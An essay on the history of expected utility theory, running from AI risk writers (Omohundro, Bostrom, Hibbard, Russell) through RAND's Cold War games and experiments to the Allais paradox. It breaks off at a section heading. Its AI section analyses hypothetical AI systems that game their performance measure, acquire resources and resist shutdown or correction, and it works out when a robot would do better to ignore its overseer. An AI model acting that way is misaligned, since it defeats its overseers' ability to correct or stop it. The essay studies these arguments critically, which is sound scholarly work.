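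AI's record only partly fits Recht's test. A formal proof is an ideal case, since a checker either accepts it or doesn't. Conversation is a poor case because people disagree about what makes a good answer, yet language models became good at it largely by training to predict the next word of a text, which is an exact and measurable goal. A precise substitute for a vague goal can evidently produce considerable skill. Cho warns that people often choose an incorrect substitute and then declare it perfect, and skill at conversation does not remove that risk. Recht's test is therefore a poor guide to what machines can learn to do, but a better guide to when a calculated answer should settle a question.

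Passing the test doesn't guarantee a solution either. Kun works on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. The goals of this work, such as speed and low memory use, are clear and measurable. But as Simon would have expected, engineers still optimize one part at a time with rules of thumb, because optimizing everything together would take too long.

Kun mainly objects that the failures Recht cites have almost nothing to do with computers. They include school closures during the pandemic, some cancer screening and the "nudges" that behavioral economists recommend to governments. Kun calls these failures of policy, in which people used the language of rationality to justify what they wanted to do. He says all the formal analysis could have been done with pencil and paper. Even the diet problem supports his point, because when Dantzig tested his simplex algorithm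 on a problem of this kind, a team of human "computers" did the calculations in 120 person-days.

Kun seems right about the book's examples, but his objection is weaker against the older argument, because neither Horkheimer's complaint nor the story of the landmines depended on machines. But an official who applies a rule by hand may notice that it fits a case badly and speak up, while a program will apply it to everyone unless its designers have allowed for exceptions. Kun thinks Recht would have made a stronger case by discussing the programs that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again.

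## The AI risk writers: the utility maximizer as a warning

The critics of computing feared that people would hand decisions to machines that can only calculate. Writers on AI risk imagine a machine that calculates superbly, and they fear it for that reason. They often describe it with the theory of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, which they use in four ways:

- **A standard for design:** engineers should build systems that choose the action with the best expected result.
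- **A definition:** intelligence is skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are.
- **A prediction:** capable systems will come to behave like utility maximizers, even if nobody designs them that way.
- **A warning:** a powerful utility maximizer with the wrong utility function would be a disaster.

The utility maximizer can serve as a design standard, a prediction about capable systems, or a warning, and evidence for one of these may not support another. A design standard can be helpful even if no real system meets it. If someone builds a single system as a maximizer, the warning could come true even if the prediction about capable systems in general is wrong.

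### The textbook agent

Most students of AI met the design standard in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's most widely used textbook. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), treats anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent. An ideal rational agent does whatever should maximize its "performance measure", given its evidence and built-in knowledge. An outside observer uses this measure to judge the agent, which need not represent the measure itself. For example, a calculator's square-root function is an agent in this sense, although it has no representation of what makes an answer good.

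Russell and Norvig describe four designs for an automated taxi. The simplest brakes when it sees brake lights ahead. Another also keeps track of what it can't currently see, such as a car in the next lane. A third plans a route to a destination. Only the fourth uses utilities, which let it trade speed against safety and weigh how likely each plan is to succeed. They argue that a utility function can describe any rational agent, but this doesn't mean every rational agent contains one.

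The chapter's notes say that this view of agents probably goes back to economics. They credit the 1988 survey by Horvitz and colleagues with proposing expected utility as a basis for AI, so the textbook got the idea partly from Ronald Howard's students. They also mention Simon's distinction between making the objectively best choice and being rational with limited resources. The *References and Further Reading* section of another AI textbook credits utility theory to von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, and decision networks to Howard and Matheson.

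A footnote in Russell and Norvig's chapter contains an early version of the warning. If you judge a cleaning robot by how much dirt it collects, a clever robot will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. In one of the exercises, the robot earns 100 points for each piece of dirt, loses 1 point for each action, and loses 1,000 if it is not at home when it turns itself off. This robot cannot cheat, because it can only move, turn, suck up dirt and turn off. If it could also drop dirt, it could collect the same piece repeatedly and earn 98 points for every two actions. Russell and Norvig presented this as a practical problem for whoever sets the measure, not as a danger to the world.

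### Omohundro's prediction

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was working on self-improving software, used the standard to predict how AI would behave. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he quotes Good on the intelligence explosion and asks how anyone could foresee what the resulting machines will do. He answers that von Neumann and Morgenstern founded the necessary science, and that Savage and others extended it. He concedes that the economists' rational agent is a poor model of people, but he expects it to fit AI much better.

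Omohundro recognized that an AI with a complicated history might not obey any particular set of axioms, so he argued that breaking them would put it at a disadvantage. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Evolution removes faults like this only when they cause trouble. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in a car's shiny bumper every day for a month, mistaking it for a rival. Such bumpers had not been around long enough for evolution to correct the mistake. But a system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for its faults in advance, and Omohundro thought it would keep removing them until it behaved like a utility maximizer.

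He then asked what such a system would do. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. If someone changes its utility function, it may stop trying to win, so it has a reason to protect that too. More energy and computers would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. Omohundro also listed drives toward efficiency and creativity, and hoped that the creativity drive might produce music and poetry.

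Omohundro's efficiency drive includes what he called the resource balance principle. A self-improving system should shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each. Simon had found this textbook rule unusable in Milwaukee for lack of measurements. Omohundro's system would need to measure the value of each extra unit of memory or processing, and he did not explain how.

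Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) he credits Carl Shulman with one of them. An agent might change its own utility function so that it values revenge, then show the change to its rivals. They would be less likely to attack, because they would know that the agent would retaliate even if it harmed itself by doing so. This would solve the puzzle about nuclear threats that Amadae describes.

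*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's chess robot on the grounds that a program's goals have no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined them. A chess program searches through chess moves, and no chess move can stop someone from pulling the plug. This is right about ordinary chess programs and about the cleaning robot in the exercise. But Omohundro was describing a robot that can act in the world and predict the results, including the result of losing power, so its search space includes being unplugged.

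The drives also depend less on the axioms than Omohundro's presentation suggests. The chess robot only has to recognize that it can't win games while it is off, and it could do so even if it had circular preferences about where to play. Omohundro needed the axioms mainly for his claim that all advanced systems will converge on one design. That claim goes further than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which shows only that some utility function would describe the preferences of an agent that satisfies the axioms. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to write its utility function down explicitly and guard it.

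### Consistency as the absence of waste

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for expected utility in the Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He asks why an advanced AI would care about a formalism that happens to be popular with academics, and answers that if we can't describe an agent as having consistent utilities, it must be wasting something it values.

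One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million, and a dialysis machine that will save three people costs $100,000. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could have done the reverse, saving two more people and keeping $900,000. An administrator who avoids all such waste will act roughly as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he would never name one. The decision analysts' reply to the oil company's owner is similar, that she reveals how she values the graves by deciding whether to drill.

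The reasoning also applies when someone values several things. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all her apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, whatever she thinks an orange is worth.

Yudkowsky says that these demonstrations are not proofs. For proofs, he points to theorems by Richard Cox and the statistician Abraham Wald, though he says he can't reduce Wald's to a simple example. He credits the circular taxi rides to Omohundro. He doesn't name von Neumann in the Arbital essay, but he draws on him indirectly through Wald, who had modeled statistical decisions on von Neumann's games.

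The essay's prediction is also more modest than Omohundro's. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much smarter than we are, we may be unable to spot its mistakes, and it will look consistent to us. The prediction covers only how the machine appears from outside, and leaves open how it works and what its goals are.

*Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the axioms. It imagines a powerful AI as a genie that will follow whatever formula we write for choosing among plans. The post argues that if we want to steer the future in a consistent direction, our formula must satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and that we might as well accept continuity because it makes little practical difference. It compares a perfect reasoner to a Carnot engine, the theoretical limit on engine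 efficiency. No real engine reaches that limit, but engineers can still learn from it. Here the utility function is once again a standard for design.

### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in the form that most later writers discuss. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is very nearly what Horkheimer called subjective reason, but Bostrom allows that full rationality may require more. He chose a narrow definition because he wanted to predict what machines will do.

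Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and says only that such a man could still be extremely good at planning.

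Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a superintelligent machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, keeping its final goals, improving its mind and technology, and gathering resources.

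Neither thesis needs the axioms. Bostrom thinks orthogonality could hold even for a system with nothing resembling beliefs or desires. Convergence requires the agent to understand what would help it reach its goal, but not to have complete or consistent preferences. Bostrom also rejects a step that Omohundro relied on. An agent with inconsistent probabilities could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but Bostrom sees no strong general reason for it to remove every inconsistency, because it may never meet such a bookmaker or may refuse to bet, and consistency takes effort.

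He cites Omohundro's papers as pioneering, and cites the Russell and Norvig textbook on the value of information. He mentions von Neumann only as the namesake of a type of self-copying spacecraft. Yet utility theory probably made the orthogonality thesis easier to accept, because it already separates what an agent wants from what it believes. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer could run. In a draft of the paper, he wrote that the utility-function picture of a rational agent "maps perfectly onto the Orthogonality thesis".

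Maximization does matter to one of Bostrom's more alarming claims, that even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips, with a utility of 1 if it has them and 0 if it doesn't. It makes them and is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly. If another count would raise this to 99.99%, counting again would add 0.0009 to its expected utility. A utility maximizer with no better option will count again, then build better instruments to count with, and so on without end. An agent of Simon's kind, satisfied with 99%, would stop after the first count.

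### Hibbard's giant chess game

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, relied on the axioms more directly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) states all four, cites von Neumann and Morgenstern, and argues that their theorem applies to ethical preferences as well as economic ones. Hibbard wanted equations that describe how future AI systems will behave, so that people could find the dangers before building the systems.

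In his model, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation, and the list of everything so far is the history h. Let u(h) be the utility of that history, ρ(o | ha) the probability that the agent will observe o if it takes action a, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value of a history, and of taking action a after it, are then

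v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the largest v(ha) for any action a)

v(ha) = the sum over all observations o of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

Each equation uses the other, so the calculation branches through every possible future. Hibbard compares this to a giant chess game in which the world is the other player. But the world isn't trying to win, so the agent averages over the world's possible replies instead of preparing for the worst one.

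Hibbard illustrates the danger with an imaginary company called Omniscience, whose AI understands society far better than any person does. The chief executive tells it to maximize profits. A human manager would assume that this doesn't include killing or stealing, but the AI will do either if it finds a way to avoid the legal consequences. If the chief executive adds "but don't harm anyone", it's still unclear whether driving a hard bargain counts as harm.

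Hibbard thought utilities could resolve such ambiguities better than rules. In his example, a police robot sees a hitman aiming at a victim and must decide whether to shoot. Hibbard gives each outcome a value, from 0 if both people die to 1 if nobody is shot, and estimates the probabilities. Shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. But his values make the victim's life worth four times the hitman's. If we count the two lives equally and keep his probabilities, shooting has an expected value of about 0.55 and holding fire 0.6, so the robot holds fire. The utilities remove the ambiguity only because someone has already made the moral judgment in choosing them. Hibbard doubted that people could write such judgments down adequately, and proposed that AI systems learn human values statistically.

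### The argument in steps

These writers share a core argument:

1. People give a capable system a fixed objective.
2. The objective leaves out something they value.
3. The system maximizes, so it will sacrifice any amount of what they left out for even a small gain in its objective.
4. When they notice and try to correct it or switch it off, it resists, because a correction would lower its expected score.

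An example of the third step is a machine that divides 100 units of water between a factory and a town, and whose utility is the factory's output, √x for x units of water. The last unit adds only about 0.05 to an output of 10, but the machine will still send all 100 units to the factory. If its utility were √x + √(100 − x), which counts the town equally, it would give each 50. A satisficer with a target output of 9 could stop at 81 units and leave 19 for the town. But it might also take all 100 if that were the first satisfactory plan it found, so satisficing reduces the danger of leaving the town out of the utility function but doesn't remove it.

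The fourth step requires a system that looks ahead, can affect whether people correct it, and has a goal that extends past the time of the correction. A system whose goal covers only the next minute has much less reason to resist a shutdown planned for tomorrow. None of the steps requires preferences that satisfy all four axioms.

### From Wiener to Russell

The first two steps are older than any of these works and have a separate origin. In 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had refused to do military research after the war, and had criticized von Neumann's game theory for assuming perfectly intelligent and ruthless players. He warned that if we use a machine we can't effectively interfere with, we had better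 be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the scoring doesn't match what a country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, replied in the same journal that machines have no will of their own and only carry out their programmers' intentions. But Wiener's warning applies even to machines without a will, because a machine that follows its instructions exactly is dangerous if the instructions are wrong.

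Russell took up Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019) and argued against the approach of his own textbook, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He calls this the standard model. He proposes instead that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. The textbook's fourth edition (2020) also dropped the assumption that an AI system has a fixed, known objective.

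Russell's main example shows why uncertainty could make a machine accept correction. A robot is considering a plan whose value to its owner, Harriet, could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth 10 on average. If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0. But it can also propose the plan and let Harriet switch it off if she objects. There is a 60% chance that she approves, and the plans she approves are worth 30 on average, so leaving her in control is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either alternative.

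Decision analysts use this calculation to find the value of information. Harriet's answer is worth 18 − 10 = 8 to the robot, just as a perfect test for oil was worth 24 to the drilling company. Russell has therefore rejected the fixed objective but kept expected utility. He has also restored a step that a machine acting alone would skip, in which someone reviews the recommendation before it is carried out.

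The result depends on the robot being uncertain about the plan's value and on Harriet knowing what is good for her. A robot that already knew the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking. If Harriet wrongly approves bad plans and rejects good ones with probability e, waiting is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e. This falls below 10 when she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, and the robot then does better to ignore her. A machine that estimated a high rate of human error would therefore have little reason to leave the switch alone. Russell's proposal also assumes that people have preferences stable enough to learn, and Simon's account of officials in Milwaukee may be a reason to doubt that.

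### Wanting without a utility function

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely much less on utility theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where their argument does not start from the axioms. They also change the first step of the older argument. Companies train their AI systems rather than program them line by line, so nobody writes an objective into them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce systems that act as if they want things, because persistently working toward a goal is a good way to succeed at hard tasks. They also expect that nobody will have chosen what these systems want. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, though we ended up inventing sweeteners that have no calories.

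This makes the problem harder than it was for Wiener or Hibbard's chief executive, since even a perfectly worded objective would not help if training produces different wants. It also removes the need to show that an AI will satisfy the axioms. But the book's conclusion that a superintelligence would kill everyone still depends on something like maximization. An AI that wanted moderate amounts of a few things might get them and leave people alone. At least one of its wants must be one that more matter and energy could always serve a little better, like the count of 32 paperclips.

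## Did the Cold War analysts really give up judgment?

Writers on AI risk borrowed their picture of the rational agent from Cold War analysts who, according to Erickson and colleagues, had taken judgment out of rationality. These analysts may have added rules to judgment, made rules their ideal, or let rules make actual decisions. We need separate evidence for each, because someone can want a rule that settles everything and still use judgment in daily work.

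### Scientists working for commanders

Operations research began by adding calculation to military leaders' judgment. Thomas, in *Rational Action* (2015), describes how scientists in Britain and the United States had begun by 1941 to collect and analyze combat data to improve the ordinary plans these leaders were already making. The scientists studied which designs would meet the military's requirements and how to get more out of the equipment on hand.

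Thomas is also wary of how historians choose their stories. According to Richard Cottle's review in Shen's *Book Reviews* (2016), Thomas finds two narratives in the literature, one about science's slow and incomplete progress in improving policy and the other about the growing dominance of technology and rationality. In both, the narrator diagnoses failures and picks episodes accordingly. Erickson and colleagues' account fits the second narrative fairly well. A historian looking for routine, useful collaborations might never have come across Bales and his twelve categories of conversation. This is a reason to look for more cases, but it doesn't show that the historians' cases are unusual.

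Thomas's book gives some support to what the historians say about the ideal. According to Cottle's review, Thomas writes that decision theorists ultimately wanted to define a rational decision so completely that no decision maker could object that the analysis had left something out. With such a definition, the oil company's owner, who was uneasy about the burial ground, would have no objection left. The theorists admitted that they could never achieve this, but they still treated it as the goal, which is what the historians mean by an ideal.

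### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two groups at RAND designed rival games about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both from RAND's archives.

The mathematicians went first. One of them, Alexander Mood, wrote in 1954 that war gaming had become a method for problems once thought "answerable only by appeal to the judgment of experts". His colleague Olaf Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply data, but not to use their intuition while it ran. In their game, the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. The countries could trade, form alliances, sabotage each other and go to war. The rules set the damage from a hydrogen bomb at fixed percentages, at worst 60% of a country's capital, 40% of its population and 30% of its military.

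The players used nuclear weapons several times. In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other almost at once, and the player for an imaginary Middle East then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of imagined time and ended in atomic war.

Helmer described the human player as something like an "analogue computer", a black box that receives stimuli and produces strategic decisions. This is one of the plainest statements of the ideal that the historians describe. But the mathematicians had no formula for how a government would react, so they relied on the players' judgment even though they described it as a component.

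RAND's social scientists thought the game left out politics. One of them, Paul Kecskemeti, had argued in 1952 that even the most quantified social science rests on data that someone has interpreted, and therefore on judgment. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues designed their own game, which RAND staff played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each region played leaders in the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, with no fixed list of moves. Referees could reject a move as unrealistic, after arguing about it with the player, or leak a distorted version to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. Thirteen people, including three State Department officers, spent almost all their time for a month on the fourth game. Herman Kahn was one of the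 consultants.

This game also had written rules, but they covered things like who moves next and what the referee may do. They were "thick" rules in Daston's sense, which leave players to decide what to do in situations nobody foresaw.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that those who had called for bold policies usually became as cautious as the governments they had criticized. Emery argues that the game's realism engaged players' emotions and ethical intuitions, although the surviving records contain no explicit moral arguments.

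The comparison is too loose to establish this. The designers told every team except the American one to act as its government probably would, and no government was using nuclear weapons in war in 1955. The two games also had different players. The game theorist Martin Shubik told Weintraub that war gamers half-joked that the way to make a game go nuclear was to remove the generals and diplomats and give more power to people in their early twenties. Reid Pauly found a similar pattern in 26 later games at MIT, which followed the social scientists' model. Only two went nuclear, and elite players were more reluctant than others to use nuclear weapons. Their reluctance was more consistent with concerns about deterrence, practicality and reputation than with strictly ethical arguments.

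Erickson and colleagues write that no RAND analyst doubted that rationality consisted of rules, but Speier's group of social scientists seems to be a counterexample. Its members believed that nobody could quantify political life, and they built a game that left decisions to the individual player instead of a model. They considered the game scientific, even more so than RAND's other methods, so they were not rejecting reason in favor of instinct. Universities and the State Department took up the game, but the social scientists stayed on RAND's fringes throughout the 1950s.

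### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

RAND's mathematicians had evidence against game theory's predictions from early on. In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had two people play this game a hundred times, with payoffs in cents. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the numbers. The players knew their moves only as 1 and 2, but here "cooperate" corresponds to staying silent in the prison story and "defect" to confessing:

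| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

As in the symmetrical version, each player does better in any one round by defecting, whatever the other does. If both had defected every time, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had cooperated every time, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. In fact Row earned 40 cents and Column 65.

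Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together with the earnings, these counts tell us what happened overall:

| Outcome | Rounds | Row's total | Column's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Row defected | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Only Column defected | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| All rounds | 100 | 40 | 65 |

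The players' notes help explain the pattern. Row was unhappy that Column earned more from cooperation, and defected regularly to make up for it. Column would punish Row by defecting in the next round, and called Row "the stinker". They had settled into cooperation by round 83 and kept cooperating through round 98. Row defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. The players were weighing fairness, resentment and the approaching end of the game, none of which appear in the payoff table.

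Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally play Nash equilibria. Nash objected that the hundred rounds formed one long game, in which each player could instead cooperate until the other defected, then defect forever. If neither knew when the game would end, this would be an equilibrium, and with a hundred rounds it was very nearly one. Nash was surprised at how much money the players had wasted, and remarked, "One would have thought them more rational." Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation.

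Flood's 1958 paper, *Some Experimental Games*, also proposes a new rule, that bargainers split the difference. Suppose a seller would accept $400 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to $600. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows any price in between, but Flood's rule gives $500. So Erickson and colleagues are right at least about Flood, who lost confidence in game theory as it stood and looked for a better formula.

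A 1952 experiment produced a similar response. Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, Nash and Evar Nering had groups of people bargain over how to share winnings, with strict limits on how they could negotiate. The results gave mixed support to the theory. When the players were in symmetrical positions, they often agreed to share equally. The experimenters recommended using unsymmetrical games in future, so that no split would be obviously fair. This is sensible for testing a theory of competition, but it treats the players' sense of fairness as a nuisance. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015), a blog post that quotes the Nash biography *A Beautiful Mind*, reports a more drastic response from Milnor, who lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction but remained a RAND consultant for another decade.

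### Public and private doubts

Defenders of the historians' thesis can reply that such doubts had little effect because they stayed in memos and memoirs, while the public saw the theorems. Richard Bellman's case fits this reply. Stuart Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002) reprints passages from Bellman's 1984 autobiography about his years at RAND. Bellman writes there that mathematics and computers cannot solve society's important problems because we can't describe systems that involve people or tell what our choices will lead to, and "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise."

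This concedes much of what the critics of computing wanted, but it appeared about thirty years after the work it discusses, and it did not lead Bellman to leave such problems to judgment. He describes starting with problems in which everything is known and modifying them step by step, first by adding uncertainty with known probabilities. The goal was then to maximize an expected value, so he kept a precise goal while making the uncertainty more realistic.

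Helmer was also more modest in private. He told a RAND committee in May 1954 that people were not very good at predicting political events.

But other analysts published their doubts. Flood's paper came out in 1958, and RAND published Lave's *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* in 1960. Lave's paper discusses experiments that found little cooperation even in repeated play, although Luce and Raiffa had suggested that reasonable people would cooperate if they played repeatedly. Lave tried to defend their suggestion by attributing the conflicting results to differences between economists' and psychologists' techniques.

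Thomas Schelling published deeper doubts. In 1957 he reported asking people to imagine dividing $100 with a partner without communicating. Each would write down a claim, and if the claims added up to more than $100, neither would get anything. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are a Nash equilibrium, so the theory gives no reason to prefer 50–50 to 83–17. Schelling thought people solve such problems by looking for an outcome that stands out. What stands out depends on what the players notice and expect each other to notice. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling compares deducing such understandings by logic alone to proving "that a particular joke is bound to be funny", in a passage Crawford uses as an epigraph in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*.

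So the doubts were easy to find by 1960, and the thesis needs a different argument about influence, possibly one based on money. Weintraub recounts that RAND received a couple of million dollars from the Ford Foundation around 1950. A series of grants from 1953 encouraged social psychologists and economists to adopt and test mathematical theories such as game theory, so even the money for studying human behavior helped spread the formal methods.

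Formal methods were probably also easier to pass on. A student could learn the simplex algorithm from a book, but had to find a dozen specialists and spend weeks with them to learn from the political game. If this is right, people in later fields could learn the mathematics without the analysts' experience of its limits, even though nobody had hidden those limits.

### More than one tradition

The label "Cold War rationality" also suggests more unity than there was. Paul Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015) follows game theory through several communities that wanted different things from it. One was the military-funded mathematicians who treated zero-sum games as a branch of optimization. In Weintraub's summary of the book, games with more players suited military planners less well because questions of power and trust kept coming up. At the University of Michigan, Anatol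 Rapoport and others used the prisoner's dilemma to study how conflicts end. Rapoport became an opponent of Kahn, and members of the Michigan group led a protest "teach-in" against the Vietnam War. In the 1970s, biologists developed what Erickson calls "game theory without rationality" by applying game theory to animals, whose strategies evolve without anyone choosing them.

Even within the mathematics, people had to decide what counted as solving a game. Shubik told Erickson that this choice was almost "an act of projection of self onto society". An analyst who prefers Nash's approach assumes that players cannot make binding agreements, while von Neumann and Morgenstern were mainly interested in the coalitions that players form. The analyst cannot work out from axioms about utility which of these better describes an alliance.

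Erickson was also the lead author of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, and the two books are compatible. People can use the same tools for opposite purposes and still agree that rational conduct must follow rules. But that shared belief explains less as the uses diverge. It doesn't explain why one group planned for nuclear war and another organized a protest, and the biologists did not need the belief to use the tools.

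Weintraub warns against histories in which each stage of a science simply produces the next. He is thinking of economists, who tend to describe their current theories as the natural result of earlier ones. A history that went straight from von Neumann through RAND to Omohundro's chess robot would have the same fault. It would leave out the people who used game theory for other purposes and the reasons AI researchers chose expected utility.

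Foka-Kavalieraki objects that Erickson and colleagues leave out the Chicago school. On this account, the Princeton and RAND tradition treated decisions as a matter of control, while Chicago economists studied the choices people actually make. Milton Friedman complained in 1949 that abstractness and mathematical elegance had partly become ends in themselves. The two sides could be hostile. In 1963 the Chicago economist Ronald Coase recommended auctioning radio frequencies in a report for RAND, and RAND suppressed it. The incident is evidence of a quarrel about markets, but it also shows that the two sides were in contact.

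Some Chicago writing does defend the judgment of the people involved. Foka-Kavalieraki quotes Richard Posner, a judge and economist, who argued in 2003 that courts should follow the intentions of the parties to a contract even when another term looks more efficient to the court, because the parties have their own money at stake and know their business better than a judge. But Friedman's complaint was different. He wanted theories that predicted the facts, and a theory can do that without leaving any room for judgment. His student Gary Becker described people in every part of life as choosing the available option they most preferred. Including Chicago therefore limits what the historians can claim about American social science as a whole, but it does not supply a rival theory of judgment.

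### What the evidence supports, and what could change it

Analysts added rules to judgment. Wartime scientists did this when they worked on commanders' plans, and decision analysts later built their method around combining the two.

The claim that rule-following became the ideal is right about some influential analysts, including Mood, Helmer, Marschak and Kahn. It also fits doubters such as Flood, who responded to the failure of one rule by proposing another. It is wrong about Speier's group and about Savage, who left the choice of a small world to judgment and experience. Schelling is harder to classify because he kept the language of game theory but denied that deduction could settle its most interesting problems. The ideal was common and well funded, but people inside RAND openly disputed it.

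There is much less evidence that rules took over actual decisions. The paint factory was a real but narrow attempt at this. Project SCOOP's calculations started from a war plan that senior officials supplied. The mathematicians hoped to test real strategies with their Cold War game, but it produced no definite results. Amadae's claim about the command of nuclear weapons would need evidence that officials followed a calculation against their own judgment.

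Archives could supply such evidence if historians followed particular decisions, such as buying a bomber or choosing targets, from the analyst's first draft to the final order. If officials regularly accepted results they disliked without asking for new assumptions, that would greatly strengthen the case that rules replaced judgment in practice. If they sent the analysis back until it agreed with them, they were mostly using the rules to support decisions already made.

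Private papers could also change the conclusion about the analysts' ideal, since strategists did not always believe what they wrote. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND warned in 1958 of a "delicate balance of terror", but the historian Ron Robin, whom Emery cites, argues that he never really thought a Soviet nuclear attack was likely. Letters in which Mood or Helmer admitted to exaggerating for the Air Force's benefit would weaken the historians' case.

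Some of this evidence may be out of reach. The mathematicians recorded their two-week game in full, and the recordings might reveal whether the players followed the rules mechanically or argued about them, but RAND no longer has a machine that can play recordings from 1954. In *RAND and the Information Evolution*, a history of computing at RAND, Ware (2008) reports that many early activities left no documents at all. Most of the letters, memos and personal notes about others have vanished or are in boxes in garages and attics. If few doubts about rules survive in RAND's files, that is only weak evidence that few people had doubts.

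## Must a rational agent obey the axioms?

The doubts at RAND were mostly about how widely formal methods could be applied. The French economist Maurice Allais and the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg attacked the axioms themselves, using examples in which sensible people seem to break them on purpose. If people can have good reasons for breaking the axioms, a highly capable machine might break them too.

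### Allais's two choices

In May 1952, economists and statisticians met in Paris for a conference on risk. During a lunch break, Allais asked Leonard Savage to make two choices of this kind, with prizes in millions:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Large chances | 1 for certain | 10% chance of 5, 89% chance of 1, 1% chance of nothing |
| Small chances | 11% chance of 1, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 5, otherwise nothing |

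Many people choose a certain 1 million when the chances of winning are large, but a 10% chance of 5 million when the chances are small. The prizes Allais published were 100 million and 500 million French francs, according to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019).

No utility function allows both. Taking the certain million requires

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Taking the 10% chance of 5 million requires

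0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1), which is the reverse.

Being very cautious about money doesn't make the two preferences consistent. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the certain million is better only if u(5) is below 1.1, and the 10% chance of 5 million is better only if it is above 1.1.

Savage later found a way to show where the conflict lies. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets:

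| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble with a 1% chance of nothing | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 11% chance of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay 1 under either option in the top two rows and nothing under either option in the bottom two. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical, so the independence axiom and Savage's sure-thing principle both require you to choose the same way in both.

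### Savage corrects himself

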